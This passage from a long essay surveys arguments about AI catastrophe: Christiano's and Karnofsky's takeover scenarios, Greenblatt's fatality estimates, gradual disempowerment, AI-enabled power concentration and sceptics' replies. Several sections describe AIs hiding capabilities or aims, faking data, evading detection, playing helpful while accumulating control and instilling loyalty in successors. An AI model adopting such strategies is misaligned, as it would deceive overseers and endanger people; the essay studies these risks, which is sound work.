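Christiano also doubts that an AI could hide how capable it was, because developers constantly train AIs to do impressive things, and that training would weed out any AI that held back. This is a good argument for abilities that developers reward, but a weaker one for abilities they only test for, such as skill at sabotage. It does not rule out an AI hiding its aims, because Christiano accepts that a very wide range of motives would produce good behaviour in training. If he is right, overseers would have a fair idea of how powerful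 their AI was but know much less about what it would do with that power.

Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that people must succeed on the first attempt that counts but, unlike him, thinks they can learn useful things beforehand, for instance by studying deception in weaker AIs. He also expects AIs to help with alignment research well before they can take over.

In *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, published on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky tells a story in which people learn the wrong lesson from early failures. Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell and joined Anthropic in 2025; his wife is Anthropic's president. In the story, AIs fake research data and steal money through security holes. Companies train them not to, and the incidents become rare. Some people take this as proof of safety, as in Bostrom's imagined history, but the AIs may only have become better at avoiding detection. Christiano's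 2019 essay adds that if people deal well with small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one that would alarm them into acting. Researchers could learn from early failures, but these would not make anyone stop developing AI.

### Winning by numbers

Karnofsky also argues that AIs could defeat humanity without being superintelligent. They could have roughly human abilities, as long as there were enough of them. In Cold Takes he assumes that training the first such AI takes about 10³⁰ calculations and that running one copy takes about 10¹⁴ calculations per second. The computers that did the training could then supply this much work:

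10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds ≈ 300 million years

Their owner could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year. That is more than 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces and about 6% of the world's working-age population.

Both inputs are rough guesses. The figure for the compute needed to run each copy is about a tenth of the central estimate in the report that Karnofsky used. Using that central estimate with the same figure for training compute would give only 30 million copies. Karnofsky notes that the report's central estimate for training compute is also higher than his figure, and that using both central estimates would raise his total. The starting number may matter less than how fast it grows. The copies could earn money to rent more computers and find ways to run more copies on each one. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that the total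 amount of mental work done by AIs is growing more than 500 times as fast as the human total.

Karnofsky compares such a population to people on the verge of a revolution, who mostly avoid isolated, doomed attacks until they see a chance to act together. The AIs would need somewhere safe to run. Human allies might provide it, or a government might protect the AIs in exchange for help. The AIs might then grow strong enough to deter other countries from attacking, as many fairly small states do now. Even if everyone could see the AIs gathering resources, the full extent of the threat could remain unclear.

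Karnofsky accepts that people could make a takeover harder by trying to shut down the servers. He argues that AIs belonging to different companies and governments would not keep one another in check if they were willing to work together against people. But 300 million AIs would have to cooperate to act as an army. Copies of one model might find that easy, while AIs from rival companies might have different aims and expose one another. By 2025 Karnofsky himself thought many of the obstacles to a takeover might lie in this kind of coordination, as he explained in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*.

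In the same interview he suggested that the best strategy for an AI of roughly human ability might be to do nothing except be as helpful and honest as possible while people put it in charge of more and more. He thought releasing a pathogen would be one of the AI's worst options, unless the pathogen did far more harm than any known pandemic, because it would make people angry and careful without giving the AI control. In case a newer model replaced it first, the AI might try to make its successors more loyal to it. This strategy needs as much patience as the silent killer scenario, but it doesn't require killing anyone and leaves investigators far less to find.

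### Why taking control need not mean killing

To take control, an AI only has to make sure that people cannot stop it. Killing them is one way, but the AI could also make them depend on it, deter them from attacking it or keep them away from anything important. Karnofsky told Wiblin and Harris (2023), in *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over*, that he had tried and failed to understand why people at MIRI were so sure that everyone would die.

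One reason to expect survivors is that keeping people alive would take very little of a powerful AI's resources. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimates that it would probably slow the AI's industrial expansion by less than a month. He thinks that delay would lose the AI well under a billionth of everything it could eventually reach in space. Christiano made a similar argument in a comment on Soares's essay *But why would the AI kill us?*. He wrote that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that people would gladly spend far more than that on things they hardly care about, such as treating fictional characters well.

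People might also be useful to the AI. It might need human allies for a while, and killing people on a large scale would make them harder to keep. More speculatively, it might expect to meet aliens who would pay for humanity's survival. Soares finds it plausible that an AI would save records of people's brains to sell to such aliens, though whether that counts as survival is a separate question.

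Survivors could also have much worse lives than people have now. Greenblatt points out that an AI with only a slight wish to keep people alive might boil the oceans and house the survivors in a shelter. The AI would have to give up more to preserve the Earth than to preserve the people, though still very little.

Christiano nevertheless thinks billions of deaths are about as likely as not if AIs take over. He considers conflict between AIs the most likely reason. A delay of a few days would matter little to an AI that rules alone, but it could be fatal to one fighting an equal. Next, he suggests that a fairly weak AI might kill many people during the takeover because it could not otherwise be sure of winning. Or the AI might have some preference that happens to conflict with human life, such as wanting to turn the Earth into a giant data centre. He considers all three more likely than the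 reason Soares stresses in his essay, that an AI with no concern for people at all would use up what they need to live.

Greenblatt agrees that weaker AIs would be more likely to kill during a takeover. But a weaker AI is also more likely to need people to keep the power stations running, which further narrows the kind of AI that the silent killer scenario requires.

### Greenblatt's estimates

Greenblatt guesses that a takeover by misaligned AIs would have about a 25% chance of causing human extinction and would kill about half of all people on average, across outcomes ranging from few deaths to no survivors. He counts it as extinction if everyone is dead within 300 years because of the takeover. He also counts someone as dead if an AI alters their mind without consent so much that they become a very different person.

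He builds the estimate from three causes of death:

- **Industrial expansion.** He thinks there is an 85% chance that the AIs have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, and a 20% chance that a slight motive is not enough. The AIs might be impatient, or caught in an industrial race with one another, or they might simply never get round to it. That leaves about a 70% chance that a slight motive exists and is enough (0.85 × 0.8 ≈ 0.7). He then allows for AIs that care more strongly, or do not want to expand quickly, and arrives at a 15% chance of extinction from this cause.
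- **A wish to kill or harm people.** Training might leave an AI with strange preferences about humans in particular. He thinks this adds about 4%.
- **The takeover itself.** If industry does not wipe people out, he expects the struggle for power to kill about a quarter of them on average, with a 5% chance of killing everyone.

Together these give roughly a 25% chance of extinction. In the other 75% of cases he expects about 35% of people to die, which adds another quarter of humanity to the expected death toll and brings it to about half.

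Greenblatt calls these notes low-effort and the subject very speculative. In earlier comments on Soares's essay, he put the chance of extinction at about a third, then added that this now seemed too high. His calculation is useful for locating disagreements, though it can't settle them. The result depends heavily on the 85% chance that an AI would care even a little. One reader found the reasoning sensible but could not put that chance above 10–15%. At 15%, the chance that a slight motive exists and is enough falls from about 70% to 12%, and industrial expansion would probably kill everyone.

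### Is caring a little as hard as caring fully?

Soares and Yudkowsky reject that 85%. Soares writes that making an AI care about people a tiny bit is almost as hard as the whole alignment problem, and Yudkowsky makes the same point with his comparison to Windows 11. Soares thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care slightly about something resembling humans, but he expects it to satisfy that wish with an improved imitation. He compares it to people who want to preserve nature but also want to end the suffering of wild animals, and who might change nature so much that little of the original was left. *Niceness is unnatural* adds that many details of human kindness could have turned out differently, and probably would in a very different mind.

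Christiano replies that minds tend to have messy preferences, and that there are many ways an AI could come to care slightly about the civilisation that built it. He could accept a 50% chance that it would care, but not a chance as low as 10%. He also says he knows of no concrete example of an intelligent system that would reliably not care at all.

The Windows comparison is more convincing about whether an AI would give people a good future than about whether it would leave them alive. A good future depends on countless details of what people value, whereas a reluctance to kill existing people might be much simpler. Today's AIs also learn from a huge amount of human writing, so they may be more likely than a randomly chosen mind to pick up some concern for people. Both points favour Christiano. But this reluctance would also have to survive later training and any changes the AI made to itself,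 and nobody has shown that it would.

The argument that an AI would spare people because doing so would take few resources also has a gap. A billionth of the reachable universe is still an enormous amount of matter and energy. An AI that valued each extra star as much as the last might sacrifice people for those resources, even if it cared about them slightly. The argument holds only if the AI's other desires become less pressing as it satisfies them, or if it wants something that only living people can provide.

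### Three paths compared

A war between people and AIs would differ from both the silent killer scenario and the gradual takeover that Christiano describes. The table compares typical versions of each.

| | Silent killer | Takeover by many AIs | Open conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| How sudden | Nearly everyone dies at once, after long preparation | Dependence grows for years, then control may pass quickly | Fighting may start abruptly but could last a long time |
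| How visible beforehand | People see neither the aims nor the preparations | People see the dependence and some failures, but may not recognise the danger | People see some warning signs, as before many civil wars |
| How many die | Everyone | Possibly nobody, possibly everyone | Probably a great many, but not necessarily everyone |
| What could interrupt it | Someone discovers the AI's aims, or a rival AI acts first | People keep essential services running without AI, or the AIs fail to cooperate | People shut down enough computers early, or some AIs side with them |

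The paths can also merge. *AI 2027* starts like the second path and ends like the first, and a failed attempt at either could start a war. A takeover by many AIs probably gives people the most chances to intervene, but each intervention would look like it required a large sacrifice. Christiano thinks a country that slowed its use of AI would quickly fall behind its rivals economically and militarily. In a war, the threat would be obvious to everyone, but by then people might have few ways to win.

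### Does this view make AI less dangerous?

Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 20% chance that misaligned AIs take over. If a takeover almost always killed everyone, the chance of extinction would also be nearly 20%. With Greenblatt's figures it would be 5%, and the average number of deaths across all outcomes would be about 800 million. His figures therefore lower the estimated risk of extinction by roughly three-quarters but don't change the risk of losing control.

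The view may also be a reason to think a takeover is more likely, because a takeover by many AIs can begin without secret preparation, mass killing or machines that maintain themselves. Karnofsky's version does not need superintelligence either. Someone who doubts that an AI could secretly design a perfect weapon therefore has good reason to doubt the silent killer scenario, but little reason to doubt this kind of takeover.

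People with different values will disagree about how much better a takeover with survivors would be than extinction. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano said he often thinks of existential risk as the expected share of humanity's potential that is lost. By that measure, permanent rule by AIs with alien aims could be nearly as bad as extinction. Greenblatt thinks people should act much the same whether the chance of extinction after a takeover is 10% or 90%.

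Carl Shulman, another researcher who commented on Soares's essay, objected that most people care far more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. He argued that people should not warn of near-certain death if the evidence does not support it, just as climate activists should not claim that missing an emissions target will soon kill everyone. Soares answered that his essay was only about an AI with no concern for people at all, and that he was not claiming to be highly confident that nobody would survive in any form.

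Greenblatt may be right that the number of survivors should not change how hard people try to prevent a takeover. But how the takeover would happen should affect what they look for. Someone who expected AI to kill everyone without warning would search for secret laboratories and stolen computing power. The patient AI that Karnofsky describes would have neither, and Karnofsky would watch most closely for AIs interfering with the training of other AIs.

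## The case that slow decline and human misuse are dangers of the same order

Closely monitoring AI training would catch only the dangers that start with an AI's aims. Some researchers do not rule out a surprise attack by an AI, but they treat it as one of several ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Many lesser harms might gradually weaken society until it could not recover. People might use AI to kill on a vast scale or to rule everyone else permanently. The economy might also stop needing people.

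### Small harms and a final shock

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) separates decisive risk from accumulative risk. A decisive catastrophe comes from one abrupt, large-scale event, as in the silent killer scenario. In an accumulative catastrophe, a series of smaller disruptions weakens society until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, where individually minor emissions add up. She thinks the usual debate about existential risk has neglected accumulative risk. The philosopher Toby Ord, for instance, wrote that a true existential catastrophe must be "the decisive moment of human history".

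Her method is systems analysis, which studies how the parts of a complex system affect one another. A disturbance, such as a software fault, starts in one place and spreads to whatever depends on it. It may then grow, because each failed part puts more strain on the rest, as when the loss of one power station blacks out a whole grid. Past some threshold, the system tips into a different state.

Earlier harm can make a survivable shock fatal. Suppose a country has 100 essential services and needs at least 50 of them to keep going. If all 100 are working when a cyberattack knocks out 30, the country still has 70 and can make repairs and recover. But if earlier troubles had reduced it to 75, the same attack would leave it with 45, and it would collapse. The troubles can also make one another worse. For example, people who no longer trust the news are slower to follow emergency instructions,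 so repairs take longer and may still be going on when the next shock arrives.

Kasirzadeh's main example, the "perfect storm" scenario, is set in 2040, when AI assistants and connected devices run most of daily life. Forged videos and personalised propaganda have made sensible public debate nearly impossible. People cannot tell a friend's message from a fake, and anyone who falls for one lie becomes easier to fool with the next. Criminals break into household devices and use them to attack power grids, and AI has made biological weapons easier to develop. Governments, including democratic ones, watch their citizens constantly, so trust falls and people keep their opinions to themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth, and the world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc.

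Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts crash financial markets that were already unstable, and riots follow. Years of disinformation have left people too divided to cooperate in restoring order. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks, which made only small errors in normal conditions, begin to fail badly. Governments busy with their own emergencies cannot organise a joint response, regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may never recover.

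That last step is the hardest to believe, because past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, and points to how COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. Close connections explain how a collapse could reach every country, but not why the survivors could never rebuild. According to a 2020 analysis cited by Grey and Segerie, an irrecoverable collapse is possible but extremely unlikely. Kasirzadeh also allows for a weaker version of her hypothesis, in which the result is catastrophic but not existential, which is much easier to defend.

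Another objection is that nobody could predict how so many small harms will combine. Kasirzadeh answers that the real world is this complex, and that this is a reason to monitor the harms together. She proposes a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. For decisive risks, she proposes central control of advanced AI, modeled on nuclear non-proliferation. But nobody yet knows which measurements would show that a society was close to its threshold, and she leaves that to future research.

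### An economy that no longer needs people

Society breaks down in Kasirzadeh's scenario, whereas *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a society that keeps running, and may even grow richer, while people slowly lose their influence over it. This scenario requires neither an AI that plots against people nor a sudden jump in AI ability.

Kulveit and colleagues observe that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well today, partly because people control them deliberately, by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy. These systems also need people to work. Kulveit and colleagues think this need may matter more than deliberate control, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

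In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and labour's share of the economy has stayed near 60% for over a century. Farmers and shippers supply a café because its customers have money, and most of the customers have money because somebody needs their work. If AI could do that work better and more cheaply, wages would largely disappear and most people would spend less. A company that insisted on human managers would lose business to one that did not. Earlier machines took over particular tasks and people moved on to harder ones, but an AI that could do nearly all mental work would leave them far fewer jobs to move to.

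States need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gives rulers a selfish reason to keep them educated and reasonably content. Countries that live on oil revenue, known as rentier states, depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. A government that taxed AI companies and used machines as police could ignore its citizens even more easily, since its police would never refuse to fire on a crowd. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, told Robert Wiblin that "life can only get so bad when you're needed". Culture has a similar safeguard, because an ideology that destroys its followers normally dies out with them, but one that AIs produced and spread would not need living followers.

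In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people live comfortably on investments or state payments while their share of economic decisions keeps shrinking. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials until they cannot afford basic necessities. People could die out this way without any human or machine having decided to kill them.

Kulveit and colleagues argue against relying on one of these systems to fix another. If voters made the state tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, people would depend for their living on a state that no longer depended on them. Kulveit and colleagues also expect companies that profit from replacing workers to spend some of the profits on shaping laws and public opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades. So they doubt that people would stop the process just because they noticed it. They write that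 nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing it, and that making each AI do what its designers intend would not be enough.

### Would everyone lose power, and would they accept it?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people could lose their wages and still own the economy. If AIs earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AIs do earn wages, governments can tax them heavily. Most people might still become powerless in such an economy, but its owners would not. The paper also questions whether the few dozen people who run the leading governments and AI companies would lose control if their AIs were aligned, since truthful AI advisers would warn these leaders, who are few enough to strike a deal. Its guess is that a world where alignment works and everyone loses power anyway is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power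 or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

Defenders of the argument reply that people can own something without controlling it. Britain's tax office still collects money in the king's name, but he has no say in how the government spends it. This comparison partly works against them, because English kings noticed that they were losing power. Parliament fought a civil war against Charles I and beheaded him, and his son James II fled the country when a rival invaded. A better reply is that leaders may knowingly accept a bad bargain. Someone who can be rich and powerful for life by relying on AI may not care much what the AI does after they die, and a rival who refuses the bargain may fall behind.

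The critic considers slow decline less urgent than an AI takeover or a coup, because people would have time to understand it and powerful AIs to help them respond. This is reassuring only if people can still act on what they learn. The critic also tried to build the strongest version of the argument and found it more convincing than expected. In that version, about 20 leading companies develop AIs, the public comes to accept AIs spending resources on pointless projects of their own, and fewer and fewer people want the truthful AIs that are available.

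Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group both describe societies that barely resist as they slide towards disaster. Jedlička argues that their accounts include only feedback loops that make matters worse, whereas new technology has often provoked organised resistance. The Luddites, English textile workers, smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm workers broke threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. Jedlička also expects the United States, China and the European Union to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, which makes a uniform worldwide loss of control less likely.

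The complaint is a little unfair to Kasirzadeh, whose diagram of accumulating risk includes temporary recoveries, though nobody in her 2040 scenario organises to bring one about. Resistance may also fail. The Luddites did not stop the looms, and Kulveit and colleagues think AI surveillance might let governments break up protests before they grow. Nor does Jedlička conclude that the future is safe. People will act on what they expect AI to do, so serious social conflict could start before very advanced AI exists. That conflict might force governments to change course, but in a society as fragile as the one in Kasirzadeh's scenario, it might also trigger collapse.

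### Who, if anyone, meant to kill

People who hear that AI could cause extinction often ask how. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, answer with a decision tree and a story for each branch. By omnicide they mean the killing of all or almost all humans, which is slightly broader than extinction. The tree amounts to a series of questions, and a case belongs to the first branch that fits:

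1. Did it happen without anyone, human or AI, intending to kill? Then it was unintentional.
2. If someone did intend to kill, was it a state?
3. If not, was it some other institution, such as a company?
4. If not, was it an individual or a small group?
5. If no human intended it, did an AI?

An intention to kill some people is enough, even if the killer never meant the deaths to spread so far.

In the unintentional story, robots gain legal rights and take over the economy. Covering farmland with solar panels becomes more profitable than growing food, and most people starve. This is close to the worse outcome in *Gradual Disempowerment*. In the story about states, governments program their drones to strike back at any border violation, and the reprisals escalate until leaders cannot stop them. A robotics company at war with its own government releases a disease, hoping to use its private vaccine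 as a bargaining chip. Terrorists rehearse a worldwide attack in a simulation until they have fixed the flaws in their plan.

The silent killer scenario belongs on the last branch, but Critch and Tsimerman's story for that branch begins with an open takeover. A social media AI gets hold of a more general one, and the two announce that they have taken over the internet. They win an open war with the help of human allies and keep the survivors entertained. After that, they secretly build an economy that can run without people, and then kill everyone who is left.

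The sorting rule also makes this branch narrower than it looks. If a hidden AI tricked two governments into a war that killed everyone, the deaths would count as omnicide by states. If an AI killed everyone by building over the whole planet, as in Bostrom's ending, the deaths might count as unintentional. Even if the five branches cover every possibility, the list does not give their probabilities, so it does not show that they are equal risks.

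Suppose an engineered disease that an AI helped to create kills almost everyone. The tree is useful for comparing versions of this disaster that differ only in who sets it off. Critch and Tsimerman write that each branch needs different prevention, but they propose none, because any remedy raises the political question of who should hold the power to enforce it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) lists measures for different kinds of risk, such as identity checks on customers to prevent misuse. The table combines a few of Chin's measures with other possible remedies.

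| Instigator | What happens | Who is responsible | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | A disease escapes from a research laboratory | The laboratory and those who regulate it | Stricter safety rules and proper study of earlier accidents |
| A state | A government uses the disease as a weapon | Its political and military leaders | Treaties and inspections |
| An institution | A company releases the disease during a conflict with its government | Its executives | Outside audits and protection for whistleblowers |
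| Individuals | A small group gets help from an AI model | The group, and perhaps the model's supplier | Identity checks, monitoring for misuse and secure models |
| An AI | The AI arranges everything without a human order | Perhaps its developers, for negligence | Tests for hidden aims and closer oversight of AI agents |

A test for hidden aims would help mainly in the last row. In the other rows, the AI might pass the test because it was doing exactly what its users asked or had made an honest mistake. Early detection of new diseases and fast vaccine production could save lives in every case.

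### Other ways to divide the risks

Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside published an earlier classification in 2023. Its four categories, as Chin reports, are malicious use, an AI race, organisational risks and rogue AIs. Malicious use covers deliberate acts by states, institutions and individuals in the later tree. Rogue AIs roughly match its last branch, and many organisational risks, such as accidents at AI companies, would be unintentional. The later tree has no separate branch for the race. Companies or countries racing one another need not intend any deaths, but their haste could make deaths more likely on every branch. The 2023 classification therefore mixes who or what does the harm with the conditions that make harm more likely, which is untidy but useful to anyone deciding what to change.

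Grey and Segerie name misuse, misalignment and systemic risks as the three main causes of risk. Systemic risks arise from the way AI fits into society and do not require any single AI to go wrong. Grey and Segerie call races and accidents "amplifiers" that make all three worse. They warn that the categories overlap, and cite a review of more than 1,600 documented AI risks, many of which do not fit neatly into any one category.

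Chin's own classification lists six catastrophic risks: attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; sudden loss of control; gradual loss of control; environmental risk; and geopolitical risk. Chin describes them along seven dimensions, including whether someone intends the harm, whether humans or AIs cause it, and whether it follows a direct path or emerges from many interactions. In a biological attack, for example, humans cause the harm intentionally and directly.

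Leading AI companies typically test their models for abilities related to weapons, cyberattacks and sudden loss of control, according to Chin. These tests don't usually cover gradual loss of control. A test of a single model seems unlikely to detect it, because the danger lies in how a whole society uses AI. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring society instead, for example by tracking what fraction of major corporate decisions AIs make.

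### When a few people hold the power

An existential catastrophe can happen without killing anyone. In *Extreme power concentration*, written for the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Hadshar (2025) imagines a company, Apex AI, whose systems learn to do AI research in 2029. Chinese rivals are close behind, so the US government puts all American AI development under a nine-member council. Apex gets three seats and supplies the council's AI advisers.

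By 2032, AI companies generate most federal tax revenue. The president proposes blocking a merger that would put 60% of the computing power for American AI under one company. The council's models predict economic collapse if the merger is blocked, and the proposal fails. By 2035, the US economy has tripled in size. Executives at the merged company could seize power openly, but they do not need to because they already steer every major decision through advice that subtly favours them.

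Large undertakings have always required many people, any of whom might refuse to help. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 at its peak. A small group with a large AI workforce would not have to persuade anyone. It might stage a coup with military AIs secretly loyal to it, grow rich enough to ignore the government, or control what everyone else knows. Hadshar expects each of these to make the others easier.

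Hadshar also gives reasons why it might not happen. Someone who seized one government would still be far from ruling the world, and strong competition could give many groups capable AI. Almost everyone, including most people who are powerful now, has an interest in preventing it. Whether such a regime would be an existential catastrophe depends on whether it could last. Past dictators needed human soldiers and officials, who might turn on them. AI that reliably obeys its owner, which is usually a sign that alignment has worked, could remove that weakness and help keep the regime in power.

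### Separate paths, or preparation for a strike?

If engineers invented a perfect detector of hidden aims and every AI passed, the silent killer scenario would be impossible. The detector would also expose secret loyalties, which would close off one route to a coup. But a terrorist could still get help from an honest AI, a ruling group could still rely on openly obedient AIs, and workers could still lose their place in the economy. In that sense these dangers are separate, and they may also unfold at different speeds. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* points out that slow disempowerment would still threaten worlds that had survived the faster disasters.

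If people kept control of their economies and armies, a hidden strike would be harder but still possible. Automated factories, power stations and armies would help an AI kill people and keep running without them, and in gradual disempowerment people build these openly, for profit and defence. An AI that improved fast enough might manage without that help, as Yudkowsky expects, but a slower one probably could not.

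Slow decline could make a hidden strike by a misaligned AI much more likely to succeed. In an invented example, a strike has a 2% chance of success if people still run essential services and a 20% chance if machines do. If the two worlds are equally likely, the overall chance is 11%. Cutting the chance of the automated world to 25% would lower the overall chance to 6.5%, even without progress on alignment. Someone who worries only about a hidden strike might therefore still care about slow decline.

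Human misuse could also make it easier for a misaligned AI to take over. A commenter on the post *AI-enabled coups* argues that anyone who attempted a coup with AI would have to trust the AIs to seize power, and could not easily use people to control them. If the AIs were misaligned, they could keep the power for themselves. Kasirzadeh's scenario allows for something similar, because she does not say who launched the cyberattack on the power grids. If an AI did, its strike brought down a civilisation that would have survived had earlier troubles not weakened it.

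Slow decline would make a surprise attack easier but give an AI less reason to attempt one, because an AI that already ran the economy and the army would have little need for it. The danger of an attack might therefore be greatest partway through the decline, when machines can already keep themselves running but people can still switch them off.

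## The case that extinction is too narrow a focus

People who expect a sudden killing, a gradual takeover or a slow decline all think AI could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Other researchers think this possibility gets too much attention. They make three separate criticisms, which people often run together:

1. An AI is unlikely to kill everyone, because physical, economic and institutional obstacles would stop it first.
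2. Nobody can estimate the probability of extinction well enough to guide policy.
3. Talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that are already happening or that researchers understand better.

A person can accept any one of these and reject the others. Brittany Smith, of Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, expressed the worry about attention early, in July 2023, when the Guardian asked five researchers how AI might destroy the world. The other four, including Yudkowsky and Yoshua Bengio, described ways that machines or their users might kill or overpower humanity. Smith answered that the harms AI was already causing were a catastrophe of their own. Some governments were using algorithms to look for benefit fraud, and people the software wrongly accused struggled to challenge it. Smith called such harms existential for the people who suffer them. That is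 a much broader use of the word than is usual in this debate, but the argument doesn't depend on it, or on extinction being improbable.

Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* accepts that highly intelligent AI could pose extreme risks, but prioritizes more urgent harms because researchers have limited resources.

### Obstacles in an AI's way

In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 essay, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues write that when one species has wiped out another, it has done so by competing for resources, hunting or changing the environment. They argue that AI can do none of these on its own. It does not compete with people for energy and chips, because people supply both. It cannot hunt anyone unless people give it weapons, and its effect on the climate depends on how many data centres people build. They conclude that a superintelligence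 would want to preserve humanity, much as people have reason to preserve the plants that make their oxygen.

For an AI to operate without people, someone would have to automate mining, shipping, power stations, chip factories and the laying of internet cables. Robotics is advancing more slowly than software, so Richards and colleagues expect this to take a long time. They call each major step a "checkpoint", where people could see the danger growing and intervene. They accept that extinction by a rogue superintelligence is possible, and that a less intelligent AI could kill millions if someone put it in charge of nuclear weapons.

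The biological argument is the weaker half of their case. The spread of plants in the Late Devonian period may have changed the atmosphere enough to wipe out three-quarters of all species, many of them more intelligent than plants, and they use this to argue that intelligence does not decide which species survive. But if so, plants caused a mass extinction without any hostile aims, by changing the environment, and people die the same way when Bostrom's AI builds over the planet.

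The economic argument is stronger because the obstacles are real and many are visible. But a chance to stop only helps if people take it, and in *AI 2027* people watch robots take over the economy and carry on because it makes them rich.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea of checkpoints through several critics. The psychologist Steven Pinker wrote that the way to deal with an all-powerful, malevolent computer is simple: "don't build one." In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then the chairman of Google's parent company, suggested that people would notice an AI trying to wipe them out and would switch it off. By 2023 he was calling AI an existential risk, though mainly because of human misuse.

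Swoboda and colleagues doubt that people could intervene once a superintelligence existed, because it could make money on financial markets, manipulate people, break into computer systems and keep copies of itself in many places. But they infer these powers from the definition of superintelligence, so they assume much of what Richards and colleagues dispute. Swoboda and colleagues are more convincing about the earlier decision not to build a superintelligence. People would have to recognise a dangerous AI in advance and then agree to stop, and no leading AI company joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, called for in 2023.

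### "AI as Normal Technology"

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made a fuller case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the world but left people in control. They accept that AI's abilities will probably grow indefinitely. But they distinguish ability from power, the capacity to change one's surroundings, and think people can keep a very able AI from gaining dangerous amounts of power. Those who fear superintelligence doubt this, and so concentrate on giving the AI the right aims.

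Much of the essay is about how slowly people put new technology to use. Electric power barely raised productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first generating station, until factory owners redesigned their buildings around production lines. AlphaZero and self-driving cars improved through similar cycles of trial and correction, but AlphaZero needed only hours of practice, while the cars took more than two decades because a mistake on the road can kill someone.

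Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same caution to weed out dangerous systems. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI told to make paperclips uses up the world's resources to do so. Narayanan and Kapoor consider a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it stole them or ignored traffic laws, in their view, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone let it run anything important.

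This is a good answer to the fear of an AI that takes its orders too literally, but a poor answer to the treacherous turn, because an AI planning one would do the small jobs well. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem, which developers can work on by testing for it, using other AIs to detect it and examining a model's internal workings. If all that failed, financial controls, safety rules and secure computer systems would still limit what a deceptive AI could do.

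Slow adoption protects people mainly from an AI that needs them to give it power, as in Christiano's account of growing dependence, and less from one that takes power by breaking into computers. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan write that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". They meant human attackers, but the same is true of a hostile AI. The 2025 essay also leaves out military AI, where an AI might most easily be in a position to kill.

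The essay has drawn several replies. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, disputes the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can control it without aligning it. *AI is not normal technology* disputes two checkable predictions by Narayanan and Kapoor, who wrote that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. It argues that events have already proved these predictions wrong or soon will. The prediction about persuasion matters more for the silent killer scenario, since a hidden AI would probably need human helpers at first.

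### What the sceptics now accept

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, stressed that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. Their position moved further in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), which announced a new research organisation, STABL, and set out its outlook. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, take recursive self-improvement seriously and want early warning of it. The 2025 essay had allowed that self-improvement might be possible, but it called a gradual increase in automation more likely and rejected scenarios of very rapid progress.

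They still don't accept that a superintelligence would overcome every obstacle. They expect people and organisations to set the pace of change, and they criticise both AI company chiefs and some of the industry's fiercest opponents for assuming otherwise. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended ones. When they tested whether AI agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. They plan to repeat the test regularly, which is wise because one generation of models failing is weak evidence that the next will fail.

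The change is smaller than it may look, since the 2025 essay already compared AI to electricity and expected its abilities to keep growing. But it narrows the dispute. Both sides now think it is worth watching for an AI that improves itself, which is the starting point of many versions of the silent killer story. They still disagree about whether such an AI could use its abilities to gain power before people and institutions blocked it.

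### A probability that nobody can calculate

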